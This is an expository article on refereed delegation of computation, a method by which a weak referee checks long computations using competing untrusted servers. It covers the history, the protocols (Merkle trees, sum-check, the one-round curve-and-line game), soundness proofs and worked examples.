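# Refereed delegation of computation with competing untrusted servers

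## Checking work done by a server you do not trust

Refereed delegation is a method for getting a correct answer from computers that may be faulty or dishonest. A weak party, the referee, gives the same long computation to two or more powerful servers. If their answers differ, the referee uses a short protocol to find a piece of the computation small enough to check alone. The referee gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, meaning that it follows the protocol exactly. The referee does not need to know which server is honest.

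Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed the method for cloud computing in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), drawing on older theory about games between two provers. Others have since adapted it to blockchains and neural network training, and a related proposal has two AI systems debate before a human judge. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of the original protocols is now in commercial use.

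Suppose a laptop owner needs an intensive analysis of genome data. According to Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, the owner could rent a hundred computers for twelve hours for less than $200 at 2015 prices. One machine of the same speed would need fifty days. As a precaution, the owner pays two cloud companies to run the same program on the same data, and they return different answers.

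A server can return a wrong answer even when nobody intends to cheat. Walfish and Blumberg point out that cloud providers run large, complex systems, have no strong incentive to make sure every run is correct, and don't let customers see what happens inside. A misconfigured machine, a corrupted disk or a failing chip can each produce a wrong answer that looks like a right one. Providers can also have motives to cheat. A company that sells model training could stop early and return an approximate result, or plant a backdoor in the model.

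### Why the obvious remedies fall short

Rerunning the program on the laptop would take the fifty days that renting was supposed to save. Asking a trusted third party to rerun it doesn't help either, because if such a party existed and had the capacity, the laptop's owner would have hired it in the first place.

A majority vote requires little work from the owner, but it needs a third server to break ties, and two of the three must be honest. Voting also works badly when servers fail together, since two servers with the same bug will outvote the one without it. Such shared failures may well happen, because clouds often run the same hardware and software.

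Spot checks suit a customer with many small jobs, who can rerun a sample of them. They are likely to catch errors only if errors are common. If one job in a thousand is wrong and the customer reruns ten, the chance of finding the error is 1%. Trusted hardware attests to the program it ran, but the customer must then trust the chip and the layers of software beneath the program instead of the server.

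A server could also send a full record of its work, but reading all of it takes about as much computation as redoing the work.

The most serious alternative is a cryptographic proof, where a single server returns its answer with a short certificate that anyone can check quickly. This needs no honest server, so its guarantee is stronger than anything refereed delegation offers. However, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the server must do at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program takes. It cites a neural network of 125 million parameters, small by current standards, for which proving one forward pass took over a minute and one training step about 15 minutes. *Game of Coding* (2026) gives about 100 million gates (elementary operations) as the typical limit for a single proving server. A laptop performs that many simple operations in well under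 a second. Proofs make sense for small computations on which a lot depends, which does not describe the genome job.

### Two runs must part at a single step

Refereed delegation relies on the fact that if two runs of a program begin in the same state and end in different states, there is a single step that both runs enter in the same state and leave in different states. The referee only has to judge that step, not the whole computation.

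To make this exact, treat the computer as a deterministic machine, one whose present state fixes its next state. A configuration is the complete state at one moment, including memory, registers and position in the program. Write $C_0$ for the configuration at the start, which the program and its input determine, and $\delta$ for the rule that carries out one step, so that $C_{i+1} = \delta(C_i)$. The sequence $C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_T$ is the execution trace. (If one run halts sooner than the other, let it repeat its last configuration until the lengths match.)

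Suppose two servers claim traces $C_0, \ldots, C_T$ and $C'_0, \ldots, C'_T$ with $C_0 = C'_0$ and $C_T \neq C'_T$. Let $j$ be the smallest index at which the traces differ. Since $j$ cannot be 0, $C_{j-1} = C'_{j-1}$ and $C_j \neq C'_j$. The rule $\delta$ allows only one successor to the shared configuration $C_{j-1}$, so at least one server's claim about this step is false. The referee can find out which claims are false by applying $\delta$ once to $C_{j-1}$ and comparing the result with $C_j$ and $C'_j$.

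Here is a toy machine whose configuration is one number. Each step doubles the number, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First server | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 27 |
| Second server | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 30 | 61 | 23 |

The answers are 27 and 23. Both servers have 15 at step 3, but their traces differ at step 4. The referee computes 2 × 15 + 1 = 31 and rejects the second server, which claimed 30. The second server's last two steps, from 30 to 61 and from 61 to 23, are correct, so a referee who checked only the end of the run would find no error. Traces can also agree again after an error and then differ a second time. This does no harm, because any step where they go from agreeing to differing will expose a false claim.

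The argument requires the computation to be deterministic. A program that uses random numbers must take them from a seed that all parties share. Different graphics chips may also add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, which would make two honest servers disagree.

If at least one server is honest, the referee will accept the right answer however many others lie, except for whatever small chance of error the protocol allows. If every server lies, the referee has no guarantee. Servers that agree on a wrong answer never trigger a dispute, and if they disagree, the referee still accepts a wrong answer from one of them.

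### Hashes and Merkle trees

For a short computation, the servers can send their traces. The genome job is too long for that. If it uses 8 gigabytes of memory and runs for a trillion steps, a full trace would hold a trillion copies of the memory, and a laptop with a one-terabyte drive has room for about 125. The referee needs a way to compare configurations without receiving them.

A hash function $H$ turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte digests. Some inputs must share a digest, because there are more possible inputs than digests. Two different inputs with the same digest are called a collision, and $H$ is collision-resistant if no efficient algorithm can find one. For SHA-256, the generic search takes around $2^{128}$ evaluations, far more than anyone can perform.

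Collision resistance lets the referee compare configurations by comparing their digests. Different digests always mean different configurations, and equal digests mean equal configurations unless somebody has found a collision. It also prevents a server from sending a digest and later producing a different configuration that matches it.

Any fixed hash function has collisions, and an attacker's program could have one written into it. The formal definition therefore uses a family of hash functions, from which one is drawn at random after the attacker has finished preparing, as Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. In practice, people use SHA-256 and treat it as such a draw.

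If the digest is a plain hash of the whole memory, a referee who wants to check one word still has to read all 8 gigabytes. A Merkle tree removes that burden. Take a memory of eight words, $m_0$ to $m_7$, and hash upwards in pairs:

- each word gives a leaf hash, $h_i = H(m_i)$;
- neighbouring leaf hashes give $h_{01} = H(h_0, h_1)$, and likewise $h_{23}$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$;
- these give $h_{0123} = H(h_{01}, h_{23})$ and $h_{4567} = H(h_{45}, h_{67})$;
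- the top pair gives the root, $R = H(h_{0123}, h_{4567})$.

The referee keeps only $R$. To prove that the word at position 5 is $m_5$, the server sends $m_5$ with three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. These are the siblings of the nodes on the path from the leaf to the root, and together they form the membership proof. The referee then computes

1. $h_5 = H(m_5)$,
2. $h_{45} = H(h_4, h_5)$,
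3. $h_{4567} = H(h_{45}, h_{67})$,
4. $H(h_{0123}, h_{4567})$, which must equal $R$.

Forging a membership proof for a false word $m'_5$ against the same root $R$ is at least as hard as finding a hash collision. The true and forged computations both end in $R$. If the pairs that went into the last hash differ, the server has found a collision. If they are the same, both computations have the same $h_{4567}$, and the same argument applies one level down. At the bottom, the inputs $m_5$ and $m'_5$ differ, so there must be a collision somewhere on the path.

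A proof needs one sibling for each level, so its length grows with the logarithm of the memory size. For eight gigabytes, which is about a billion ($2^{30}$) 8-byte words, the proof is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. If a step overwrites $m_5$, the referee repeats the four computations with the new word and the same siblings to get the new root. A laptop that stores only the 32-byte root can therefore check a single write without storing the memory itself.

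The root does not prove that the contents are correct. A server can build a valid Merkle tree over a wrong configuration, and only a dispute with another server will reveal the error.

### Two kinds of soundness

A protocol is sound if a cheater is unlikely to get a false answer accepted. Thaler gives the standard definitions of two kinds of soundness for a single server, which differ in the cheaters they cover. Statistical soundness bounds the chance of successful cheating by any server, even one with unlimited computing power. Computational soundness bounds it only for servers that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Any protocol that relies on a Merkle tree is only computationally sound, because a server with unlimited power could search until it found a collision.

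By convention, the chance of successful cheating must be at most 1/3. The exact bound matters little if an honest server always passes, because the referee can run the protocol twenty times with fresh randomness and reject if any run fails. This lowers the chance to about 3 in ten billion.

Refereed delegation can be computationally or statistically sound. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of the 2011 work, presents a protocol of each kind. The computationally sound protocol works for any efficiently computable function and takes a logarithmic number of rounds. The statistically sound protocol takes one round but covers a narrower class of computations. At the time, all known one-round protocols with a single server were only computationally sound.

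### Comparing polynomials at one random point

Statistically sound protocols cannot rely on hashes, so they use the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most $t$ agree on at most $t$ points.

The difference between the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $t$, and its roots are exactly the points where the two agree. Each root $r$ lets us divide out a factor $(x - r)$, which lowers the degree by one, so there can be at most $t$ roots.

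The protocols do this arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, which keeps the numbers small. The integers modulo $p$ form a field, meaning that one can divide by anything except zero, and in any field two different polynomials of degree at most $t$ agree at no more than $t$ points. This can fail outside a field. For example, $x^2 = 1$ has four solutions modulo 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7). Modulo 11, the difference between $x^2$ and $3x - 2$ is $(x-1)(x-2)$, so they agree at 1 and 2 and differ at the other nine points. Comparing them at a random point therefore reveals the difference with probability 9/11. In general, the chance of missing a difference is at most $t/p$, which shrinks as the prime grows.

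Thaler illustrates the fact with two people who want to know whether their files are identical. Suppose each file has a million characters. Each person treats the characters of their file as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 999,999, and they pick a prime just above $10^{12}$. One of them chooses a random point $r$, evaluates their polynomial there, and sends $r$ and the result, two numbers of about 40 bits each. The other evaluates their own polynomial at $r$ and compares the results. If the files differ in even one character, the chance of missing it is below one in a million. Without randomness, one of them would have to send the whole file.

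The referee must keep the point $r$ secret until the server has fixed its claim, a precaution that SHA-256 does not require. Anyone who knows $r$ in advance can add a multiple of $(x - r)$ to the true polynomial and get a false one that passes the test. Once the claim is fixed, extra computing power does not help a cheating server, because a false polynomial matches the true one on at most $t$ of the $p$ points.

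## Games between two unbounded provers, 1988 to 1997

Refereed delegation grew out of a question about unreliable communication. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, first presented in 1988, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) asked how much a weak computer can learn from an all-powerful, truthful oracle when an adversary tampers with the messages between them. They studied the case where a fair share of the messages arrive intact but the computer can't tell which. If it asks the same question often enough, it will almost certainly get a right answer, but it still has to work out which answer is right.

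The same difficulty arises with several oracles when at least one is truthful and at least one cheats. Feige and colleagues compared this to a court where two lawyers know every detail of a case and the judge has little time. One lawyer wants the judge to get the facts right and the other wants the judge to get them wrong, but the judge doesn't know which is which. If most oracles are truthful, a majority vote is enough, so the problem becomes interesting when at least half may cheat.

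The version with two oracles became the refereed game, in which two provers with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question before a referee limited to polynomial time. In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Kol and Raz (2014) credit the 1988 work with introducing the model.

Adding a competing prover can allow proofs that seem hard for a single prover to give. For example, a single prover can show that a logical formula can be made true by sending an assignment of true and false to its variables that works, but sending nothing does not show that no such assignment exists. With competing provers, the referee asks both for an assignment. The honest prover will send one if it exists, so if no valid assignment arrives, the referee can conclude that there is none.

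### Letting the provers play it out

The main protocol of 1988 covers a much larger class, PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation takes. A typical example is deciding which player can force a win in a board game that ends after a limited number of moves. A computer can try every line of play while storing only the current one, which takes little memory but a lot of time.

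The referee can find the winner by having the provers play:

1. The referee shows both provers the opening position and asks who wins. If they agree, the referee accepts the answer.
2. Otherwise, the prover who claimed a win for White plays White, and the other plays Black.
3. On each turn, the referee sends the current position to the prover whose move it is, checks that the reply is legal, and updates the board.
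4. The referee accepts the claim of whichever prover wins. A prover who fails to produce a legal move loses.

The honest prover has picked the side with a winning strategy and can compute every move, so the cheater can't win. For a game of 80 moves with 30 choices at each, the referee checks 80 moves, while a full search would cover about $10^{118}$ lines of play. With more than two provers, the referee picks two who disagree, has them play, discards the loser and repeats.

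In this protocol, the referee must know who sent each answer. On a shared line with anonymous messages, a cheater can support the right side and then discredit it with bad moves, and a referee who follows every suggestion soon has exponentially many positions to track. Feige and colleagues solved this by having $n$ oracles play on a table of at most $n$ by $n$ positions. In each turn, each oracle chooses a column and makes a move in every position in it, and the resulting positions form a row of the next table. If some column contains only winning positions for the player to move, the honest oracle plays the winning moves there, which produces a row of lost positions for the opponent. Every column of the new table includes one position from that row, so whichever columns the oracles choose next, the table after that again has a column of wins for the player to move. The honest oracle can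 repeat this until the game ends.

### What hidden questions add

Feige and colleagues also proved that if the cheater sees each of the honest prover's messages before replying, no referee can decide problems outside PSPACE, even with secret coin tosses. The proof assigns a value to each node in the tree of all possible conversations. A node's value is the largest among its branches if the yes-prover speaks there, the smallest if the no-prover speaks, and the sum if the referee speaks. The value at the root determines whether the answer is yes. A computer can evaluate the tree one branch at a time, so polynomial memory is enough.

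Games with public coins, where both provers see all of the referee's random choices, also reach only PSPACE, as does any debate in which both sides hear everything and the referee judges the transcript. According to Feigenbaum's 1998 survey, *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, this limit is very robust. Replacing one player with one that plays at random, or letting the referee read only a few bits of the transcript, leaves the class unchanged.

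The tree argument fails when messages are hidden, because a prover who can't see what the referee asked the other must make the same move at many different nodes, so nobody can choose the best move at each node separately. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who sees the opponent's hand first can always win, but a player who doesn't see it does best by choosing at random. Feige and colleagues left open whether a referee with secret coins who questions the provers separately could decide problems outside PSPACE.

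The upper limit on what such games can decide came from game theory. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, meaning that the players remember everything they have done and seen. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree. A refereed game in which the parties exchange polynomially many bits has at most exponentially many positions, so a computer can work out who wins in at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps for some polynomial $p$ of the input length $n$. The problems solvable in such exponential time form the class EXP.

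It was harder to show that a referee can reach this limit. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied provers who see only part of the conversation. They proved that the games reach all of EXP if the yes-prover can win with probability at least 1/2 when the answer is yes, and only with a lower probability when it is no. This definition is of little use to a referee, because the two probabilities could differ by an exponentially small amount, which no feasible number of repetitions would detect. A useful game needs a gap between them, such as 2/3 against 1/3.

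Feige and Kilian supplied the gap in *Making Games Short* (1997), which contains two results about separately questioned provers with perfect recall:

- With one round, in which the referee sends each prover a single question and both reply, refereed games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.
- With polynomially many rounds, they decide exactly the problems in EXP.

These games let the referee decide problems it could not solve alone, because EXP contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, credit Feige and Kilian with showing that every problem in EXP has such a game, and Koller and Megiddo with showing that no problem outside EXP does.

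Private questions let the referee decide a PSPACE problem in one round by questioning the two provers separately, whereas a public game may take a polynomial number of moves. If the referee asks nothing and each prover submits one statement, the games decide only the class $S_2^p$, as *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (2020) notes. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm could solve every problem in $S_2^p$ if it could consult a solver for problems whose yes answers have short, easily checked proofs. The same paper notes that Feige and Kilian write RG(1) for one round, while later papers count messages and call it RG(2). Much less is known about games of intermediate length, and *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010) still listed the exact power of games with any other fixed number of messages as unknown.

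### Sum-check with one prover

Feige and Kilian's games build on sum-check, a single-prover protocol that Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). The referee uses it to check a claim about a sum too large for the referee to add up.

Such sums arise from translating logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "$x$ and not $y$" becomes $x(1-y)$. If we translate a whole formula this way and add up the polynomial over all choices of 0 and 1 for the variables, we get the number of assignments that make the formula true. With 50 variables, the sum has about $10^{15}$ terms.

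In general, let $f$ be a polynomial in $k$ variables with total degree at most $d$, over a field $F$, and let $H$ be a small set of field elements, often just 0 and 1. The prover makes a claim about

$$S = \sum_{x_1 \in H} \cdots \sum_{x_k \in H} f(x_1, \ldots, x_k).$$

The referee can compute $f$ at any single point. Write $f_i(x_1, \ldots, x_i)$ for the partial sum that keeps the first $i$ variables and adds over the rest. Then $f_0 = S$, $f_k = f$, and each partial sum follows from the next:

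$$f_{i-1}(x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) = \sum_{h \in H} f_i(x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, h).$$

The protocol removes one variable per round:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(t)$, which should equal $f_1(t)$. The referee checks that its values on $H$ add up to the claimed $S$, then sends back a random field element $r_1$.
2. The prover sends $g_2(t)$, which should equal $f_2(r_1, t)$. The referee checks that its values on $H$ add up to $g_1(r_1)$ and sends a random $r_2$.
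3. They continue until $g_k$. The referee then draws $r_k$, computes $f(r_1, \ldots, r_k)$ alone and compares it with $g_k(r_k)$.

Let $f(x,y) = xy + 2x + y$ modulo 101, with $H = \{0, 1\}$. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the true sum is 7. Summing over $y$ in $H$ gives $f_1(x) = 5x + 1$. A prover who claims 9 can't send this polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so it sends $5x + 2$ instead. The referee draws $r_1 = 10$. The prover's polynomial gives 52 there, but the true value is 51, so the prover must now defend another false claim. The true polynomial for the second round is $11y + 20$, and the prover sends $12y + 20$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 52. The referee draws $r_2 = 4$, gets 68 from the prover's polynomial and 64 from $f(10, 4)$, and rejects. If the referee had drawn 0, both values would have been 20 and it would have accepted the false sum.

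A cheating prover escapes detection only if one of its false polynomials matches the true one at the referee's random point. The chance of this is at most $d/|F|$ per round, or $kd/|F|$ over all $k$ rounds.

In 1988, Feige and colleagues contrasted their model with single-prover proofs, which researchers then believed to be much weaker. The sum-check protocol overturned that belief, and Shamir soon extended the method to show that a single prover can also handle all of PSPACE, given polynomially many rounds. Competing provers were no longer needed to settle problems in that class, but Feige and Kilian showed that they could settle them in one round.

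With a single prover, the referee can't save rounds by sending all the random numbers at once. In the example, a prover who knows in advance that $r_1 = 10$ can send $74x + 18$. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 110, which is 9 modulo 101, the false total. At 10 it gives 758, which is 51 modulo 101, the true value. The prover can answer honestly from then on, and the referee will accept 9.

### One round with curves and lines

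With two provers, the referee can ask all its questions at once and still keep the important points secret, because each prover sees only half of the questions. We call them the curve prover and the line prover, and either one may be the liar.

A curve here is a path $C(s)$ through $k$-dimensional space whose coordinates are polynomials in $s$. Any $k$ points, assigned to $k$ different values of $s$, determine exactly one curve of degree at most $k-1$ that passes through them. The game can run as follows:

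1. The referee draws $k$ random points, which determine a curve $C$, and $k$ different secret values $s_1, \ldots, s_k$.
2. The referee sends the points to the curve prover, who works out $C$. For each $i$ from 1 to $k$, the curve prover replies with a polynomial $c_i(s)$, which should give the value of $f_i$ at the first $i$ coordinates of $C(s)$.
3. Meanwhile, for each $i$, the referee sends the line prover the first $i-1$ coordinates of $C(s_i)$. These determine a line along which only the $i$-th coordinate varies. The line prover replies with a polynomial $g_i(t)$, which should give the value of $f_i$ along that line.
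4. The referee compares the two sets of answers wherever they concern the same quantity.

Line $i$ crosses the curve at $s_i$, where both provers have committed to a value of $f_i$. The line prover's answer also implies a value for $f_{i-1}$, since $g_i$ summed over $H$ should equal $f_{i-1}$ at the coordinates the referee sent. The curve prover has also given a value for this, $c_{i-1}(s_i)$. The comparisons therefore form a chain that starts at the disputed total $S$, runs along line 1 to its crossing with the curve, along the curve to the start of line 2, along line 2 to the next crossing, and so on.

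The provers disagree at the start of the chain, and the referee looks for the first comparison at which they agree. The referee believes the line prover if a line leads from the last disagreement to this agreement, and the curve prover if the curve does. If they never agree, the chain ends at a disputed value of $f$ itself, which the referee computes.

Suppose the line prover is honest and the curve prover gave a false value at some crossing. The curve prover's polynomial $c_i$ is then false and matches the true one at only a few values of $s$. The curve prover knows the curve but not $s_{i+1}$, where the next comparison takes place, so the two answers will almost certainly differ there too. If they agree, the curve prover was very probably telling the truth and the line prover was lying.

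The same argument applies when the line prover lies and the curve prover is honest. The line prover knows each line but not where the curve crosses it. A random curve of degree $k-1$ passes through $k$ independent random points at $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, so the coordinates the line prover receives reveal nothing about the crossings.

In the earlier example, suppose the random points are $(3, 5)$ at $s = 0$ and $(5, 6)$ at $s = 1$. The curve is then $C(s) = (3 + 2s,\ 5 + s)$. Let the secret values be $s_1 = 4$ and $s_2 = 2$, which give the points $(11, 9)$ and $(7, 7)$. The line prover receives nothing for the first line, which is the whole $x$-axis, and the number 7 for the second. The curve prover is honest and sends $c_1(s) = 10s + 16$. The line prover claims a total of 9 and supports it with $g_1(t) = 5t + 2$, but answers the second question truthfully with $g_2(t) = 8t + 14$.

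| Quantity | Curve prover | Line prover |
|---|---|---|
| The total, $S$ | 7 | 9 |
| $f_1(11)$, where line 1 crosses the curve | 56 | 57 |
| $f_1(7)$, at the start of line 2 | 36 | 36 |

The provers disagree at 11 and agree at 7, and the curve connects the two, so the referee believes the curve prover and accepts 7. The line prover could have prolonged the dispute by sending $9t + 14$ for the second line. That implies 37 for $f_1(7)$, so the provers would still disagree. At the last crossing, the line prover's value for $f(7, 7)$ would be 77 and the curve prover's 70. The referee would compute $49 + 14 + 7 = 70$ and reach the same verdict.

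To cover all of PSPACE, the game needs a longer chain of polynomials than it does for a plain sum, including extra steps that keep the degrees low. The referee settles the game by going through the chain one polynomial at a time, as it does for a sum.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum restated the Feige-Kilian game in their 2013 paper and bounded the chance that the referee errs by

$$\frac{2k^2 d\,|H|}{|F|}.$$

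With $k = 3$, $d = 2$, $|H| = 2$ and a field of about a million elements, the bound is 72 in a million. Ordinary sum-check has a bound of 6 in a million for the same numbers. The single round has a higher bound because restricting $f$ to a curve multiplies its degree, so a false polynomial can match the true one at more points.

A sum with three variables has only eight terms, so it can be checked directly without a game. As variables are added, the number of terms grows exponentially, but the bound on the chance of error grows slowly. With 50 variables and a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, each of which fits in one 64-bit word, the chance of error is below one in 100 trillion.

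### Too much work for the honest prover

The theory of refereed games does not limit how much computation the provers do. In the board game, the honest prover has to find winning moves, which may mean searching the whole game. In sum-check and its one-round version, it has to compute the partial sums. With 100 variables that each take the value 0 or 1, a single value of $f_1$ is a sum of $2^{99}$ terms, which would take about 20,000 years to compute at a billion billion terms per second.

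This can happen even when the original problem is easy. The general method for PSPACE first turns a computation into a chain of polynomials of this kind, and the honest prover has to evaluate them no matter how quickly an ordinary program could have found the answer. The referee isn't guaranteed any savings on easy problems either, because the theory allows it any polynomial amount of time, which is enough to solve every polynomial-time problem alone. For the genome analysis, the laptop could spend its fifty days refereeing, and an honest cloud might need far longer than that to answer its questions.

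## The 2011 model of refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum kept the competing provers and the referee but limited how long each may compute. An honest server must run in time polynomial in the cost of computing the function. The referee must run in time quasi-linear in the input length $n$, meaning $n$ times some power of $\log n$. This is close to the best possible, because reading the input once takes $n$ steps.

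For an input of a billion symbols, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps would run for about 32 years at a billion steps per second. A referee that takes $n \log_2 n$ steps would finish in 30 seconds. There is no saving for functions that take only about $n$ steps to compute.

A single-server protocol had already met both limits. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published an interactive proof "for muggles", meaning provers with ordinary computing power. The prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in quasi-linear time (Jin 2024, *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*). The 2011 model requires the same efficiency and adds a second server.

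### The definition

Let $f$ be the function and $x$ the input. A protocol consists of a program $R$ for the referee and programs $P_1, \ldots, P_N$ for the $N$ servers. An honest server $i$ runs $P_i$, while a dishonest server $j$ may run any program $P_j^*$ instead. The protocol is $\varepsilon$-secure if, for every input $x$, every $i$ from 1 to $N$, and every choice of programs for the other servers,

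$$\Pr\big[R(x;\, P_1^*, \ldots, P_{i-1}^*, P_i, P_{i+1}^*, \ldots, P_N^*) = f(x)\big] \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon.$$

If at least one server is honest, the referee gets the right answer except with probability at most $\varepsilon$ over the random choices of the referee and the honest server. The definition of refereed delegation combines this condition with the two limits on running time.

The referee's program is the same for every $i$, so it can't depend on which server is honest. The dishonest programs may be designed together, since the condition covers every combination of them. For a computationally sound protocol, the condition applies only to dishonest programs that run in polynomial time.

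The limit on the honest servers is loose enough to let a server take $T^3$ steps to defend a computation of $T$ steps, which is $10^{36}$ steps for a trillion-step program. Whether a protocol is practical depends on the actual exponent and constant factors.

### One model, several papers

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published the work in several versions with similar titles. They first presented it at a workshop in Zurich in March 2011. Davenport, who attended, recorded in *Cryptography and Security in Clouds* (2011) that the speakers said practitioners wanted something useful, while theoreticians wanted unconditional proofs and fewer rounds. The talk offered practitioners a hash-based protocol with a running prototype, and theoreticians a one-round algebraic protocol that needs no cryptographic assumption.

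The two protocols then appeared separately. Canetti and colleagues presented the hash-based protocol and the prototype, Quin, in a paper at CCS, a computer security conference, in October 2011. The algebraic protocol appeared that year in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Cryptology ePrint Archive, report 2011/518). A version of that report followed in August 2012 at ICITS, a conference on information-theoretic security, as *Two protocols for delegation of computation*.

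Only half of the ICITS paper concerns refereed delegation. The other half gives two computationally sound protocols for a single server, both of which first require a long but public preparation. Only one of them takes a single round, which may be why "1-Round" disappeared from the title.

The 2013 journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation*, presents the hash-based and algebraic protocols together and leaves out the single-server half. It is the best place to find the whole model. Kol and Raz were also working on competing provers in 2011, and a journal received their paper on 14 September, a month before the CCS conference.

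### Repeating a protocol to lower the error

A two-server protocol with $\varepsilon = 1/10$ errs too often to be of much use. The referee can run $k$ copies at once, with fresh random numbers in each, and accept the answer that more than half of the copies return. This takes no more rounds than a single copy. However, the cheater sees its side of all $k$ copies together and might gain by coordinating its lies across them.

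It gains nothing, because the honest server and the referee together act as the verifier of an ordinary interactive proof. Suppose server 1 is honest. It and the referee both follow fixed programs, so we can treat them as one randomised machine facing a single opponent, server 2. Server 2 wins a copy if the referee's output there is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in any one copy.

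Now consider all $k$ copies partway through. Let $v_i$ be the opponent's best possible chance of winning copy $i$ from its present position, if that copy were the only one. We can show that its best chance of winning at least half of the copies is the chance that $k$ independent coins, which land heads with probabilities $v_1, \ldots, v_k$, show at least half heads. The proof works backwards from the end of the conversation:

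- At the end, the opponent has no choices left. The copies use separate random numbers, so their outcomes are independent and the statement holds.
- When the combined machine sends its messages, each $v_i$ moves up or down at random, independently of the others, and its average stays the same. The chance of at least half heads is linear in each $v_i$ separately, so its average stays the same too.
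- When the opponent sends its messages, it chooses one for each copy. Raising any $v_i$ can only help it, so it does best by choosing the best message in each copy separately.

At the start, every $v_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, the chance that the majority is wrong is therefore at most

$$\Pr[\text{at least } k/2 \text{ heads in } k \text{ tosses}] \;\leq\; \left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^k,$$

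where each toss lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/10$, the exact chance is 2.8% for three copies, 0.03% for eleven and about 1.4 in a million for 21.

This proof covers only statistically sound protocols. In a computationally sound protocol, $\varepsilon$ bounds only what an efficient cheater can achieve, but the proof considers the best possible messages, which such a cheater may be unable to find. Parallel repetition is known to fail for some computationally sound protocols. The hash-based protocol doesn't need it, because a cheater must find a hash collision, and the chance of that is already negligible.

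### From two servers to many

With $N > 2$ servers, the referee can run a two-server protocol between every pair, which makes $N(N-1)/2$ matches. A server wins a match if the referee outputs that server's answer. If two servers gave the same answer, both win and the referee doesn't need to run the protocol. The referee then accepts the answer of any server that has won all its matches.

Suppose server $i$ is honest. It loses each of its $N-1$ matches with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so it loses at least one with probability at most $(N-1)\varepsilon$. If it wins them all, every server with a wrong answer has lost to server $i$. All undefeated servers then have the right answer, so the referee errs with probability at most $(N-1)\varepsilon$.

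The dishonest servers gain nothing by pooling what they see across the matches. Each match uses fresh random numbers, so they could learn just as much by simulating the other matches themselves. The simulation runs in polynomial time because the honest server's computation does.

Take five servers, A to E, of which only C is honest. C gives the right answer, 42, while A, B and D have agreed to say 40 and E says 41. E also loses on purpose to its three accomplices. If C wins its four matches, the results are:

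| Server | Answer | Matches won | Matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 42 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 41 | 0 | 4 |

The referee accepts 42, whereas a majority vote would have returned 40. If each match consists of 21 copies of the protocol with $\varepsilon = 1/10$, the referee errs with probability at most 5.4 in a million. Three of the ten pairs agree from the start, so the referee runs 147 copies across the remaining seven matches, and C takes part in 84 of them.

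The 1988 knockout method, in which the loser of each match drops out, needs at most four matches here, but they must run one after another. The pairwise method runs all its matches at once, so it takes no more rounds than a single match. For a one-round protocol, saving those rounds can be worth the extra work.

### What the referee has to assume

Other methods of checking outsourced work make different assumptions about the servers. Single-server proofs and multi-prover proofs do not require any server to be honest. In a multi-prover proof, the referee questions two or more provers separately and compares their answers, but this fails if the provers can confer.

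| | Single-server proof | Multi-prover proof | Refereed delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest servers needed for soundness | None | None | At least one |
| May dishonest servers confer? | Only one server | Not during the protocol | Yes |
| If every server cheats | Referee very probably rejects | Referee very probably rejects | Referee may accept a wrong answer |
| If one server cheats and another is honest | Not applicable | Referee may get no answer | Referee very probably gets the right answer |

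The ban on conferring is hard to enforce when the provers are cloud companies with internet connections. Refereed delegation doesn't need the ban, so the dishonest servers may share all their data and follow a common plan. When the protocol succeeds, the referee learns both the correct answer and which servers gave wrong ones. In a single-server proof, a client who catches the server cheating still has no answer and must look for another server.

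Refereed delegation requires the honest server to follow the protocol, so it can't collude with the others. The one-round algebraic protocol also requires a private channel between the referee and each server, to keep the referee's random points secret. The hash-based protocol has no such secrets and works even if everyone sees every message.

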